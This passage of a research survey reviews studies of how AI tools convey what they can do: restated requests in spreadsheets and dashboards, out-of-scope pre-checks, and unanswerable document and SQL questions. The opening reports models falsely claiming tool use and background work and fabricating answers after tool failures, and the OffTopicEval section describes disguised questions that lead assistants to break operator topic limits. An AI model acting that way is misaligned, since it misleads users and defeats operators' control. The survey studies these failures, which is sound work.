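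These tests create the problem on purpose, so their rates are far above those in ordinary use. In a sample of real traffic, OpenAI used an automated monitor that read the models' reasoning and found deceptive answers 1.6 per cent of the time for GPT-5.2, compared with 7.7 per cent for GPT-5.1. These answers include false claims about tools and background work, but also invented facts and overconfidence, so the share that involves false claims of ability is unknown. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) records that the company was still checking for the same behaviours before it released its next reasoning model.

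In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) found that a clear error signal made a great difference to how honestly Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered when its tools returned nothing usable. The model never gave a dishonest answer when the tool reported an error, but did so 45.3 per cent of the time when the tool reported success with the value blanked out. The WildChat models apparently had neither signal, because the chat page gave them no information about what they were or weren't connected to.

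### Telling users outside the conversation

Some WildChat users asked the assistant whether it could run code or make pictures, and the model sometimes claimed abilities it lacked. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend showing an assistant's abilities outside the chat, for instance as a row of icons or a standard "specs sheet". They think it matters more to mark the common features an assistant lacks than those it has, because people tend to overestimate assistants. An operator can state with certainty whether its assistant has web access, because that depends on how the operator set it up. Design guidelines, such as those of Amershi and colleagues, have long called for making a system's abilities clear, but the WildChat study did not test any display.

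A trial in Japan suggests that written information may not be enough. *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?* (Nakamura and Eguchi, 2026) describes a chatbot given to 105 engineers who were building and running a large temporary network for a trade exhibition in 2025. The chatbot used GPT-4.1 and could search the network's design documents, send commands to its routers and switches, and read the project's task tickets. The researchers explained it to the 27 project leaders and 41 junior engineers, but 37 specialists from equipment makers received only the slides because of scheduling problems.

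Users could mark any answer as helpful or faulty. Of the answers they rated, project leaders marked 71.2 per cent as helpful, junior engineers 69.8 per cent and specialists 43.8 per cent. Nakamura and Eguchi attribute the gap to the missing explanation and report that the specialists tended to ask for things the chatbot could not do. One asked which product a named device was, but the chatbot had no list matching device names to products. Another asked whether an address on the network could be reached. The chatbot could not check this itself, so it sent a test signal from one of the routers, which failed because of a routing problem. An engineer who did not know where the signal had come from could easily have blamed the address.

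The comparison is suggestive at best, because the specialists rated only 32 answers and people were not randomly assigned to the groups. The specialists may also have asked harder questions, since the chatbot often wrote faulty settings for equipment whose manuals are not public. But the junior engineers knew less about networks than the specialists and were much happier with the answers, so technical expertise evidently did not make up for unfamiliarity with the tool. Explanation also had limits, since some users across the whole trial still asked for information the chatbot could not have. One asked for the names of project leaders and received a list in which every name was wrong.

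## Showing users how the tool read the request: spreadsheet formulas and what-if dashboards

Even a user who knows roughly what a tool can do has to judge each answer it gives. The tool can help by stating how it interpreted the request, as the early database system TQA did. Researchers have since built fuller versions for spreadsheets, where the user can edit that statement, and for dashboards, where the tool states its interpretation before it builds anything.

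### Giving up after two rewordings

*What It Wants Me To Say* (Liu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) describes an add-in for Microsoft Excel that accepts requests in plain language. The add-in passes each request to Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, which writes a short Python program. The add-in then runs the program and puts the result in the spreadsheet, without showing the user the program.

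The team, most of them at Microsoft, first gave five people who wrote spreadsheet formulas at work a bare version of the tool, with a box for typing requests and no guidance. In a table of astronauts, the request "add space flight and space walks" produced two new columns. One multiplied the number of flights by the hours of flight, and the other did the same for spacewalks.

Participants couldn't see why such things happened, and one wondered whether plurals or capital letters mattered. After an error, they reworded the request only twice on average before abandoning the tool. They then wanted to write a formula themselves or search the web. Even after repeated use, they had little idea of what the tool could do. They learned little even when a request succeeded, because they couldn't tell which part of their wording had worked.

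This was an informal trial with half-hour sessions, but its results contrast with those for ChartGPT, where two users were slow to give up on impossible requests. The spreadsheet users gave up on tasks the tool could probably have done, since adding two columns is easy in Python. Uncertainty about a tool's scope can therefore make people give up too early or too late.

### From request to code and back

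Liu and colleagues use the term "abstraction matching" for users' difficulty in choosing words at a level of detail that the system can reliably turn into the right action. Their remedy, grounded abstraction matching, translates the user's request into code and then translates the code back into a plain-language description, which the user can edit and submit as a new request.

In the paper's example, a journalist has a table that lists each astronaut's total hours in space and missions. She wants each astronaut's average mission length. Joseph Acaba spent 3,307 hours in space on two missions, so his average is 1,653.5 hours.

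1. The journalist types "calculate average mission length". The add-in combines this with her table and sends both to Codex.
2. Codex writes a program that divides the hours by the number of times "STS" appears in the list of missions. STS is the prefix for Space Shuttle flights.
3. The add-in runs the program and adds a column of results.
4. A separate program analyses the code and describes it in steps. The second step is "column Space Flight (hr) divided by count 'STS' from column Missions".
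5. The journalist edits that step so that it counts the commas in the list and adds one. She presses "Update & Go", and the add-in joins the edited steps into a new request.

The journalist first suspects an error because some cells are blank. These cells belong to astronauts who never flew on the Shuttle, so their count is zero, and the program cannot divide by zero. The error in Acaba's row would be harder to catch. He flew once on the Shuttle and once on a Russian Soyuz, so the program would credit him with one mission of 3,307 hours, twice the right figure. The description shows the cause of both errors.

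The program in step 4 follows fixed rules, so it cannot invent a step as a language model might. It works out what kind of data each part of the code handles, because Python uses the same brackets to pick a column from a table and a letter from a word. It then fills in a template for each operation. The researchers chose words that both users and Codex would understand, such as "text" instead of the programmer's term "string". Python counts from zero, so the program adds one to positions in a list before showing them to the user.

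These rules cover only common operations and exclude, for example, loops and newly defined functions. In the main study, the add-in could not describe the code for 13 of 159 requests. When the researchers resubmitted descriptions unchanged as commands, the new code gave the same output for 85.7 per cent of 126 requests based on questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, and for 84.8 per cent of 191 requests from the study. A user who reran a description unchanged would therefore have got a different result about one time in seven.

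### What the descriptions changed

The main study compared two versions of the add-in, each used by 12 people. One version showed the descriptions, while the other gave general advice on writing requests, prompting users to break the task into steps, state what kind of output they expected and avoid relying on background knowledge. Participants had up to 15 minutes for each of three tasks, which used tables of 20 to 30 rows.

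| | With descriptions | With general advice |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who completed all tasks | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Average time for the three tasks | 32 min 38 s | 27 min 51 s |
| Average requests needed: count a city's Super Bowl wins | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Average requests needed: find average mission lengths | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Average requests needed: check houses against three criteria | 4.5 | 2.4 |

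The groups did not differ statistically significantly in time or number of requests, and they rated workload and usability similarly. Everyone completed every task, so the study could not show whether descriptions help people succeed. It also had no group without guidance, so it could not show how much either version improved on having no guidance.

The groups did reword their requests differently. People who saw descriptions moved on from a partial result to the next step 19 times, compared with 7 times for people who did not. In the house task, the tool often checked only one or two of the three criteria. The description showed this, so users could keep the partial answer and build on it. Users without descriptions were more likely to discard it.

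The Super Bowl task shows how a description can expose a silent failure. Participants had to find how many times New Orleans had won, but the tool often counted the games played there instead. In the study's table, New Orleans hosted three games and its team won one, so the wrong answer of 3 was believable. One participant saw "Host City" in the description, realized at once what had gone wrong, and directed the tool to the "Winner" column.

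Liu and colleagues conclude that the descriptions improved users' understanding of the tool's scope. They base this on what participants said while working and in interviews. Eight of the 12 found that being specific helped, and seven picked up words and phrasings that worked reliably. These are lessons about how to phrase a request, which the 1995 survey of database interfaces would class as linguistic coverage. The study included no out-of-scope tasks and did not test whether participants could predict which requests the tool would fail to carry out. Liu and colleagues note that their method does not directly address what a system can and cannot do.

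If a participant had asked for something the tool did not support, the description would have shown that the tool had done something else, but not whether another wording would work. ChartGPT's visible steps had the same limit. Also, 14 of the 24 spreadsheet participants had at least moderate programming experience, and people with less experience may find it harder to compare a description with what they meant.

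### What-if dashboards that answer another question

A spreadsheet user can sometimes check a few rows by hand. Checking is much harder with a what-if dashboard, which has sliders and charts connected to a statistical model trained on past data. The dashboard predicts how changing one thing would affect another, such as how many customers a bank would lose if it halved complaints.

For *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026), Gathani, Zeng and colleagues collected 405 what-if questions about five datasets on subjects such as bank customers, marketing and sales. They wrote 181 and generated the other 224 with GPT-4o. Two people recorded what each question meant under six headings: the subset of data, the outcome, the change to make, any constraints, the objective and the type of analysis. The two initially disagreed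 on 179 questions, or 44.2 per cent. Because careful readers can disagree this often, a tool has good reason to show users how it interpreted their request.

The researchers then asked three language models to write the code for a complete dashboard in one go, using the same 150 questions for each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced no working dashboard in 17.3 per cent of cases, GPT-5 in 20.7 per cent and GPT-4o in 44.7 per cent. Those failures were visible, but between 35.5 and 81.9 per cent of the working dashboards, depending on the model, got at least one of the six parts of the question wrong. The highest error rates for individual parts were 77.5 per cent for the objective and 58.2 per cent for constraints, among questions where those parts applied.

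The abstract presents these last two rates as applying to working dashboards, but according to the supplement they also include code that failed to run. An AI judge did the scoring and agreed with a human on 90 per cent of judgements overall, but on only 80 per cent of those about objectives. It also seems to have been inconsistent about when an objective applied, since it scored 80 questions on this point for one model and 131 from the same set for another.

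Some of the errors are debatable too. One question asked what levels of two inputs would bring a response rate to 85 per cent. GPT-5's dashboard showed where the predicted rate crossed 85 per cent, but the researchers counted this as a mistake because they had recorded the objective as maximising the rate. The figure of 77.5 per cent therefore shows that the models often had difficulty with objectives, but it is a poor estimate of how often users would get a wrong answer. The models tested are no longer current, and newer ones may misread fewer questions.

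### A reachable target reported as unreachable

One clearer failure involved a question about weeks when one sales division had fewer than 15,000 "affiliate impressions", or views of adverts on partner websites. The question was how much two other inputs, paid views and Google impressions, would have to rise for weekly sales to pass $950,000.

GPT-5's dashboard had sliders for both inputs, a chart of predicted sales and cards summarising the results. It reported that the target was unachievable because the highest sales it found were $933,027. The researchers' system, given the intended reading of the question, found increases that raised predicted sales to $1,253,612. A manager who trusted GPT-5's dashboard would have abandoned a target that the researchers' system presented as easily achievable.

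Gathani and colleagues traced the result to two faults in the code. The code applied the limit of 15,000 impressions only when calculating the starting values, and trained the statistical model on data from every week in the division. It also tested a fixed set of increases, found that predicted sales hardly changed across them, and reported that no increase would be enough. Neither fault was visible on the dashboard.

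Stating how the tool read the question might not have exposed either of them. GPT-5's code contained the limit, so GPT-5 could truthfully have listed it. But the set of increases it tried was a detail of the method, which a summary of the question would normally leave out. The user would have needed a line such as "tested increases only up to this amount" and enough knowledge to see why it mattered. Both sales figures are also predictions, so the higher one shows that the target is reachable according to a model, not that sales would actually rise that far.

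### Writing down the reading first

The researchers propose instead that the tool show how it interpreted the request before producing the final output, in a structured, readable form called an intermediate specification. A language model writes it in the Praxa Specification Language, which has named fields for the parts of a what-if question. Suppose a bank asks what would happen to customer losses if customers with one product had two and complaints fell by half. The specification names the dataset, the column that records whether a customer left, the type of statistical model and the two changes to make.

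A conventional program called a compiler then turns the specification into a dashboard. The same specification always gives the same dashboard. The compiler selects the requested subset of data before it trains the model, and it searches for the objective named in the specification. The language model no longer determines how to filter or search, so the compiler avoided both faults in the sales example.

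The language model can still misread the question. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote specifications for all 405 questions, and only 637 of the 1,215 specifications (52.42 per cent) were correct. Of the 578 incorrect ones, 58 could not produce a dashboard, so the failure would have been visible. The other 520 produced normal-looking dashboards that did not fully or correctly answer the question. One specification set a score to 0.5 instead of raising it by 0.5. Another used −5 instead of 5 for a question about the five most important factors, so its dashboard listed the least important ones.

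An error like −5 is much easier to find in a short list of fields than in hundreds of lines of code. The researchers used this to repair the specifications in three steps. First, a person compared the specification with the agreed meaning of the question and identified the type of error. The language model then wrote a new specification, using a description of that error, an instruction for fixing it and two or three worked corrections. Finally, two people checked the result. The number of incorrect specifications fell from 578 to 238, which raised the share of correct ones to 80.42 per cent. Some repairs damaged other fields, for example by replacing a change to the data with a filter.

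A system can achieve the 80.42 per cent when someone who already knows the right reading points out the mistake. Language models were too unreliable to replace that person. In a test on 405 specifications, they missed 70 of the 215 with errors and flagged 87 of the 190 without. In practice the user would have to find the mistake, but the study measured the tool's outputs, not whether users noticed errors in them. Gathani and colleagues call a test with users the essential next step. They did not try the same guided repair on the directly generated code, so their claim that specifications are easier to repair is plausible but untested.

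Most of these failures involve supported requests that a model misread. The benchmark leaves out questions about trends over time, causes and chains of several analyses, which the language does not cover. When the researchers found a question that the language could not express, they extended the language and regenerated the specifications. For example, they added a way to select the top quarter after finding a question about customers with "higher" salaries. This was a reasonable way to develop the language, but it removed the out-of-scope requests from the test. The paper describes no field for a part of the request that the language cannot express, so a model may leave that part out.

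### Whether users read the restatement

In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) tested, under favourable conditions, how well marketing and sales professionals could find flaws in an AI's data analyses. Participants read plain-language accounts of the analyses, which the researchers had checked by hand to make sure they matched the code. Every task carried a warning that the AI often made mistakes. Participants had to restate the method in their own words and list its shortcomings, and the three who did best received a bonus. Participants still missed many serious flaws and caught no flaw consistently.

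In one task, the AI had to find how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tested only $1,000. This resembles the sales dashboard's inadequate search, except that here the written account disclosed the flaw. Five of 10 people noticed it when the account was in paragraphs. In a second survey, 8 of 9 noticed it when the account was in clearly separated steps, but only 4 of 9 did when each step also listed two alternative methods. The exact differences mean little because the groups were small and the second survey used newly generated accounts. Separated steps helped much less with the other flaws.

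Participants also overlooked omissions more often than explicit mistakes. This is a problem for any restatement of a request, because it simply leaves out a constraint the tool has dropped. A user who reads "maximise sales by changing the price" sees nothing false and has to remember that she also set a spending limit. A tool could help by showing her original request next to the description and marking any words it did not use.

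People who are not looking for mistakes will probably catch fewer. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) assumed that participants would read every AI explanation in detail, but they did not. In *TableTalk* (2025), participants testing a spreadsheet assistant did little checking, and evaluators later found errors in their formulas. An explanation may even reduce caution. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. The effect may be weaker for restatements, because they describe a method, while those explanations argued for an answer.

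In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) tested a Plan Mode that has since become part of Microsoft's Excel Copilot. The assistant asks clarifying questions and then restates the request as a plan of up to seven steps, which the user can edit before the assistant changes the spreadsheet. In a trial with 24 people, 14 praised the ability to edit the plan, but only 10 changed the first plan in any way, including through chat, and 2 edited it directly.

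The same people answered 88 of the assistant's 99 questions. They seem to have been more willing to answer a question than to correct a statement, which is a reason for tools to ask users to confirm an interpretation before computing anything. But many plans may have needed no changes because people had already answered the questions. The finished spreadsheets were similar with and without Plan Mode. The tasks, such as making a personal budget, had no single right answer, so the trial could not show whether a plan helps people catch a misreading.

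### Whether the restatement matches what runs

An inaccurate description can mislead even a careful user. Plan Mode writes its plan before any work begins, so the plan is accurate only if the assistant then follows it. The plan also leaves out low-level details to stay readable, so it could include a step such as "calculate average mission length" without mentioning the decision to count "STS".

Liu and colleagues generate their descriptions from the code itself, which is a much stronger guarantee, but even these can mislead, as one of their examples shows. A participant wanted to divide each astronaut's hours by the number of missions. The description read "column Space Flight (hr) divided by count ',' from column Missions + 1". Most people would read this as dividing by the number of commas plus one, which is the number of missions. But the program divided by the number of commas and then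 added 1 to the result, which gives Acaba 3,308 hours instead of 1,653.5. The participant added brackets to the request, and the next description was identical to the first.

The dashboard compiler reduces this risk because it handles every specification the same way. Its developers can test its filtering and search methods once, and the user then has to check only the fields that change from one question to the next. However, the compiler can carry out only the analyses its developers have built in.

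## Checking a request before acting on it: a voice-controlled network tool and single-purpose assistants

A restated request helps only if the user reads it and notices what is missing. A pre-check, which Tian and colleagues proposed for ChartGPT but did not build, happens before the user has a result to misread. Makers of voice assistants and customer-service chatbots have more experience with pre-checks, since their programs have to sort every request anyway.

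### Thresholds, a "none of these" class and asking a language model

Many of these assistants use a classifier, a program that learns from examples to match each request to one task on a fixed list. For example, it matches a question about a bank balance to the balance task, which the software then carries out. A basic classifier always picks a task from the list, even if none fits the request, much as ChartGPT always drew a chart.

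The simplest pre-check uses the probability that the classifier assigns to the most likely task. If it falls below a threshold set by the developer, the assistant tells the user that it cannot help. This works only if unsupported requests produce low probabilities, and a request unlike anything in the training data may still produce a high one. Alternatively, the developer can add a "none of these" class and train the classifier on examples of unsupported requests. Someone has to write those examples, and they can cover only some of what people might ask.

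A developer can also ask a language model to judge whether the tool supports a request. The prompts in *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) list the supported tasks, define an out-of-scope label, supply the preceding conversation and specify the reply format.

Early public datasets could not show how well such checks worked, because they contained almost no unsupported requests. To fill this gap, *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset now known as CLINC150. It has 22,500 requests for 150 tasks in areas such as banking, travel and cooking, and 1,200 requests that fit none of the tasks. Paid online workers wrote the requests. Some of the 1,200 are close to a supported task. For example, the imagined assistant can text the user's mother,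 but it cannot "create a contact labeled mom". Unsupported requests were hard to collect. When the researchers set topics meant to produce them, only about 69 per cent of what the workers wrote was out of scope.

In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) ran the same test on newer models. One was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, which received only the list of tasks and the option to answer "out of scope". In the table, BERT and RoBERTa are older language models that developers train for one job at a time, and Rasa is a toolkit for building chatbots.

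| Pre-check | Tested by | Supported requests matched to the right task | Out-of-scope requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, threshold | Larson and colleagues | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| BERT, extra class with 100 examples | Larson and colleagues | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| BERT, extra class with 250 examples | Larson and colleagues | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Rasa, extra class with 250 examples | Larson and colleagues | 90.9% | 66.0% |
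| RoBERTa, extra class with 250 examples | Rodrigues and Vas | 96.0% | 58.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, prompt only | Rodrigues and Vas | 89.2% | 85.6% |

In 2019, no method caught more than 66 per cent of the out-of-scope requests, although BERT rarely confused one supported task with another. Thresholds were also erratic. The share of these requests that Rasa caught with a threshold fell from 31.2 to 1.0 per cent when the researchers halved the training data.

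Haiku caught far more unsupported requests than RoBERTa, but it also gave more false warnings. The published scores imply that Haiku wrongly flagged about 160 of the 4,500 supported requests, compared with about 10 for RoBERTa. Haiku typically took about a second per request, while RoBERTa took 2.4 milliseconds. Haiku's training data may also have included CLINC150, which has been public since 2019.

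A language model has a clear advantage when a tool's functions keep changing. Rodrigues and Vas trained RoBERTa on half of the 150 tasks and tested it on the other half. It got none right because it could answer only with labels from its training. Haiku, given only a list of the tasks, got about 94 per cent right on each half.

Requests from a working system can be harder to judge. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025), from the Zurich company Telepathy Labs, combines two of the methods. A classifier handles the requests it can label with high confidence and passes the rest to a language model, which chooses between the three likeliest tasks and "out of scope". The researchers tested this on real requests from a system with tens of thousands of interactions a day. When they sent every request to the language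 model, it caught 40 per cent of the out-of-scope ones, or 70 per cent after extra training. In both cases, only about half of the requests it flagged were out of scope.

A language model that can call other programs faces a similar choice when none of them fits the request. The benchmark *When2Call* (2025) therefore gives models an explicit option to say they cannot answer. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that when every available program was irrelevant, leading models correctly called none of them 80.2 per cent of the time on average. Error rates among open-source models reached 37.5 per cent.

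### A voice-controlled tool with fifteen actions

*A Design Study on Voice-based Interaction for Immersive Network Visualization and Analysis* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool with a pre-check that guards against a different problem. The user wears a virtual-reality headset and sees a network of points joined by lines. In the researchers' data, each point is a school student and each line is a friendship or a case of bullying. The user speaks commands such as "color nodes by grade", and the tool carries them out using fifteen permitted actions, including selecting, colouring and moving points and calculating simple statistics.

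1. Speech-recognition software turns the command into text.
2. The language model GPT-4o mini corrects misheard words, such as "notes" for "nodes". At the same time, a separate call to the model judges whether the command is too vague to act on.
3. If the command is too vague, the tool asks a short clarifying question and does nothing else.
4. Otherwise, the model writes a list of actions and the database queries they need, and the tool runs them.

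Lee and colleagues tested the steps after speech recognition on 175 written commands. The tool passed all 120 core cases and 89.8 per cent of 49 harder ones, which included rare actions and unfamiliar transcription errors. The remaining six commands required operations the tool lacks, such as finding a path through the network. The researchers counted a clarifying question as the right response, and the tool gave one for three of the six commands. For the other three, the model generated plausible-looking queries that ran without an error. For example, a request for the shortest chain of friends between two students might end with those two students highlighted but no chain.

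Three out of six is very little evidence about how often this happens. The 95 per cent confidence interval (Wilson's method) runs from roughly 19 to 81 per cent. The researchers also chose the six commands to probe the tool's limits, so the commands are not a sample of what users ask.

The published prompts help explain why the check fails. They instruct the model to treat a command as clear if it contains a recognisable verb, and to let it through unless it is "genuinely vague". A request for the shortest path between two students is clear, so it should pass. The prompt for the last step then requires at least one action for any command that can be acted on. None of the fifteen actions means "unsupported", and ChartGPT's slots had the same gap.

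A user would have learned little even from the three successes, because a clarifying question implies that better wording would help. That belief kept users of PLANES and ChartGPT rewording impossible requests. It would make more sense to give the check the list of fifteen actions and have it determine whether those actions can carry out the command. Lee and colleagues call for explicit ways to recognise and show such limits but did not test any.

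The existing check also gives some false warnings. "Which student has the most friends" is a supported request, but the tool asked for clarification.

Checking a request should not add much delay. Speech recognition takes about a second, and the steps after it take 1.73 seconds in total. Of that, 0.66 seconds goes to correcting the text and checking it for vagueness, which happen at the same time. The tool needs the correction anyway, so the check delays the user only if it takes longer than the correction. A check against the list of actions could probably run at the same time too.

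Ten students, seven in sociology and three in computer science, tried the tool. After a ten-minute tutorial, they explored three open-ended questions, such as whether bullying happens mostly within groups, like smokers, or between groups. They then rated the tool and gave interviews. All ten found voice commands easy to use and preferred speaking to typing. Participants considered the delay acceptable.

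The researchers chose not to measure how long tasks took or whether participants reached correct answers. They also do not report how many unsupported requests people made or whether anyone noticed an invented result. They write that the check was enough to keep the user experience stable, but a participant who received a convincing wrong picture might have been just as satisfied.

### Assistants that could answer but should not

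The network tool cannot find a path because nobody has written the code for it. A bank's chatbot, by contrast, runs on a language model that could often answer a customer's chemistry question correctly, but the bank has restricted it to banking. If the chatbot answers anyway, the customer may be happy, but it has still failed because the bank has lost control of what it does.

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, tests how well models keep to such limits. The instructions for each of its 21 assistants set out a role, permitted and forbidden topics, and a sentence for declining requests. One assistant, BankHelper, explains how to check a balance or activate a card and must decline anything beyond basic banking support.

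ChatGPT wrote 50 suitable questions for each assistant, and three people checked them. For the out-of-domain requests, the researchers took 3,351 short multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of models' knowledge in subjects from anatomy to law. They had a language model rewrite each question to look like part of an assistant's normal work while still asking for the same fact. In a separate test, five models correctly answered 81 to 85 per cent of the original questions and 67 to 71 per cent of the versions disguised for BankHelper. This suggests that assistants that declined such questions were mostly following instructions rather than lacking the knowledge to answer.

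The table gives the English results for 11 of the models.

| Model | Suitable questions accepted | Plain out-of-domain questions refused | Disguised questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 98.9% | 37.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
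| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Qwen-3 (30B) | 84.6% | 81.9% | 24.0% |
| Phi-4 (15B) | 95.1% | 83.7% | 27.8% |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 73.7% | 94.2% | 18.2% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

Most of these models refused the plain questions fairly reliably, but only Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on all three measures. GPT-4o mini refused nearly all the disguised questions but also refused more than a third of the suitable ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku, unusually, answered most of the plain questions but refused most of the disguised ones. Perhaps it classed a stray exam question as harmless but an elaborate disguise as suspicious. Newer models have replaced many of these, so the ranking matters less than how widely models with similar instructions differed.

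Answering one out-of-domain question also made an assistant more likely to answer others. When Llama-3.3 played a human-resources assistant, it refused 99.6 per cent of plain out-of-domain questions, but only 53.0 per cent after it had answered a disguised one in the same conversation. Checking each message separately should avoid this problem, but it might misjudge a short follow-up question that depends on earlier messages.

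Lei and colleagues tried two remedies that add text after the user's message. P-ground instructs the model to forget the message for a moment and concentrate on the operator's instructions. Q-ground instructs it to reduce the message to the shortest equivalent question, which should remove any disguise. The full prompts for both then require the model to state yes or no before it answers, so each is a kind of pre-check within the reply. Because both include this step, the results cannot show how much of any gain came from it alone.

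| Model | Q-ground: suitable accepted | Q-ground: disguised refused | P-ground: suitable accepted | P-ground: disguised refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.4% | 74.5% | 98.2% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81.9% | 70.6% | 56.6% | 93.8% |
| Mistral (24B) | 76.3% | 89.4% | 79.7% | 99.3% |
| Qwen-3 (30B) | 88.6% | 73.3% | 86.2% | 96.8% |
| Phi-4 (15B) | 90.8% | 75.1% | 84.4% | 80.0% |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 92.7% | 19.5% | 37.1% | 69.3% |
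| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 91.4% | 37.1% | 98.3% | 85.4% |

For Llama-3.3, P-ground raised the refusal of disguised questions from 4.2 to 85.4 per cent and hardly changed how the model handled suitable ones. GPT-5 improved by about ten points with either remedy, with almost no effect on suitable questions. But P-ground made Gemma-3 refuse nearly two-thirds of suitable questions, and Q-ground cut its refusal of plain out-of-domain questions from 94.2 to 63.8 per cent. In Hindi, P-ground reduced the share of suitable questions that Mistral accepted from 66.6 to 18.6 per cent, but in English it raised the share. An operator would have to test such a remedy on its own model, in every language its customers use.

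The benchmark leaves out the requests that a bank would probably see most often. Few customers ask their bank about anatomy, and the disguised questions are deliberate attacks. *Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) used 200 real questions to a JPMorgan chatbot for a cash-management product, 46 of them off-topic. GPT-5.2, using a prompt that another language model wrote, judged 72 per cent of all 200 correctly, whereas a check that never flagged anything would have scored 77 per cent.

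Lakara and colleagues also trained a much smaller model on real harmless questions and artificial off-topic ones. It was right 76 per cent of the time, still below the score for never flagging anything, but it was better at separating on-topic from off-topic questions. On macro F1, a measure that gives the two groups equal weight, it scored 0.66 out of 1, compared with 0.45 for GPT-5.2 and 0.44 for never flagging. The results suggest that high refusal rates on exam questions are weak evidence of how well an assistant handles real questions near the edge of its topic. The test included only 46 off-topic questions from one product, so it does not show that small trained models are better in general.

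### When a document resembles the question but lacks the answer

The limit of what an assistant supports is even harder to find when it answers from documents. This kind of assistant searches a collection for text similar to the question and passes the best match to a language model. The matching document may be about the same person and subject and still not contain the answer.

In *ELOQ*, Peng, Nian and colleagues (2024) created more than 10,000 questions of this kind from 2,000 news articles. They had a language model list an article's claims, hid some of them and asked the model to guess what was missing without seeing the article. They kept the guesses that the article did not support and turned them into questions. For example, they used an article reporting that the American football player Justin Jefferson is fit to play after an injury to create a question about how his catching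 ability influenced the Minnesota Vikings' decision to choose him in the 2020 draft. The article does not discuss this.

Similarity gives no warning in such cases. The researchers ran the questions through five search methods, which ranked each question's source article first 46 to 56 per cent of the time, depending on the method.

How often a model then responded that the article lacked the answer depended heavily on the prompt. With a basic instruction to answer from the document, GPT-3.5 did so for 13.9 per cent of the questions and Llama 3.3 for 71.0 per cent. Two worked examples raised these figures to 62.4 and 82.0 per cent. A third prompt, which told the models to reason step by step and to state explicitly if the document could not answer the question, produced 61.1 and 92.0 per cent.

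Peng and colleagues credit the larger models' gains to better reasoning. But the third prompt was the only one that explicitly allowed the models to decline, and that may have helped as much. This test contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that declined every question would have scored 100 per cent.

For a separate test that included answerable questions, the researchers trained a small classifier for each of three models, using the numbers the model computes internally as it processes the question and the article. Each classifier recognised unanswerable questions more accurately than its model did when asked directly. Some of this advantage may be artificial, because the same method produced the training and test questions, and the classifiers could have learned patterns specific to that method.

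## Database questions that have no answer: PremiseSQL and ABISS

A database, like a news article, can cover the right subject and still lack the answer. The gap is harder to see in a database because someone using a text-to-SQL tool often looks only at the query's result, which may be a single number. *ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues, 2026) illustrates such gaps with a small university database. The table below shows some of its columns.

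| Table | Some of its columns |
|---|---|
| students | student_id, first_name, last_name, department |
| teachers | teacher_id, first_name, last_name, department |
| courses | course_id, course_name, credits, department |
| student_courses | student_id, course_id, grade |

Suppose someone asks which courses a teacher named Rossi gives. The database cannot answer, because no table connects teachers to courses. But teachers and courses both have a department column, so a language model could join them on that:

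```
SELECT course_name
FROM courses JOIN teachers ON courses.department = teachers.department
WHERE last_name = 'Rossi'
```

This query runs and lists every course in Rossi's department. If the department offers 14 courses and she teaches 2 of them, 12 of the entries are wrong, and they look the same as the 2 correct ones. The database software checks only that the query follows the rules of SQL and that the tables and columns exist. It never receives the original question, so it cannot detect the mismatch.

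*TrustSQL* (Lee, Chay and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a test on a database that had a column for the attendance at each orchestra show but none for the capacity. When the researchers asked "What is the average attendance capacity for all the shows?", GPT-3.5 wrote a query that averaged the attendance, and the database returned 1326.4. Their system also used GPT-4o to check the question beforehand and the query afterwards, but neither check caught the error.

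### How often models notice

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PremiseSQL*, measured how often models notice flaws in questions. They took 1,800 questions from Spider and BIRD, two standard text-to-SQL collections, and made a flawed version of each. For eight of the nine kinds of flaw, GPT-5.1 rewrote the question, then another model and human reviewers discarded unsuitable versions. The reviewers approved 2,248 of 15,192 candidates. For the ninth kind, the researchers kept the question and hid part of the database's description from the models being tested.

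They tested 16 models, including recent ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on all 3,600 questions. The reply format had one field for the SQL and another for a reason. Unlike ChartGPT, these models could always decline a question by leaving the SQL field empty.

Each model received the questions three times, each time with a different prompt. The first prompt only asked for SQL. The second added that the question might contain errors and that the model had to check whether it was valid. The third said that the question was flawed, which was false for the 1,800 original questions. The table gives averages across the models.

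| Prompt | Flaws detected | SQL withheld for flawed questions | SQL written for sound questions | Sound questions judged valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request for SQL | 31.9% | 17.7% | 98.8% | not asked |
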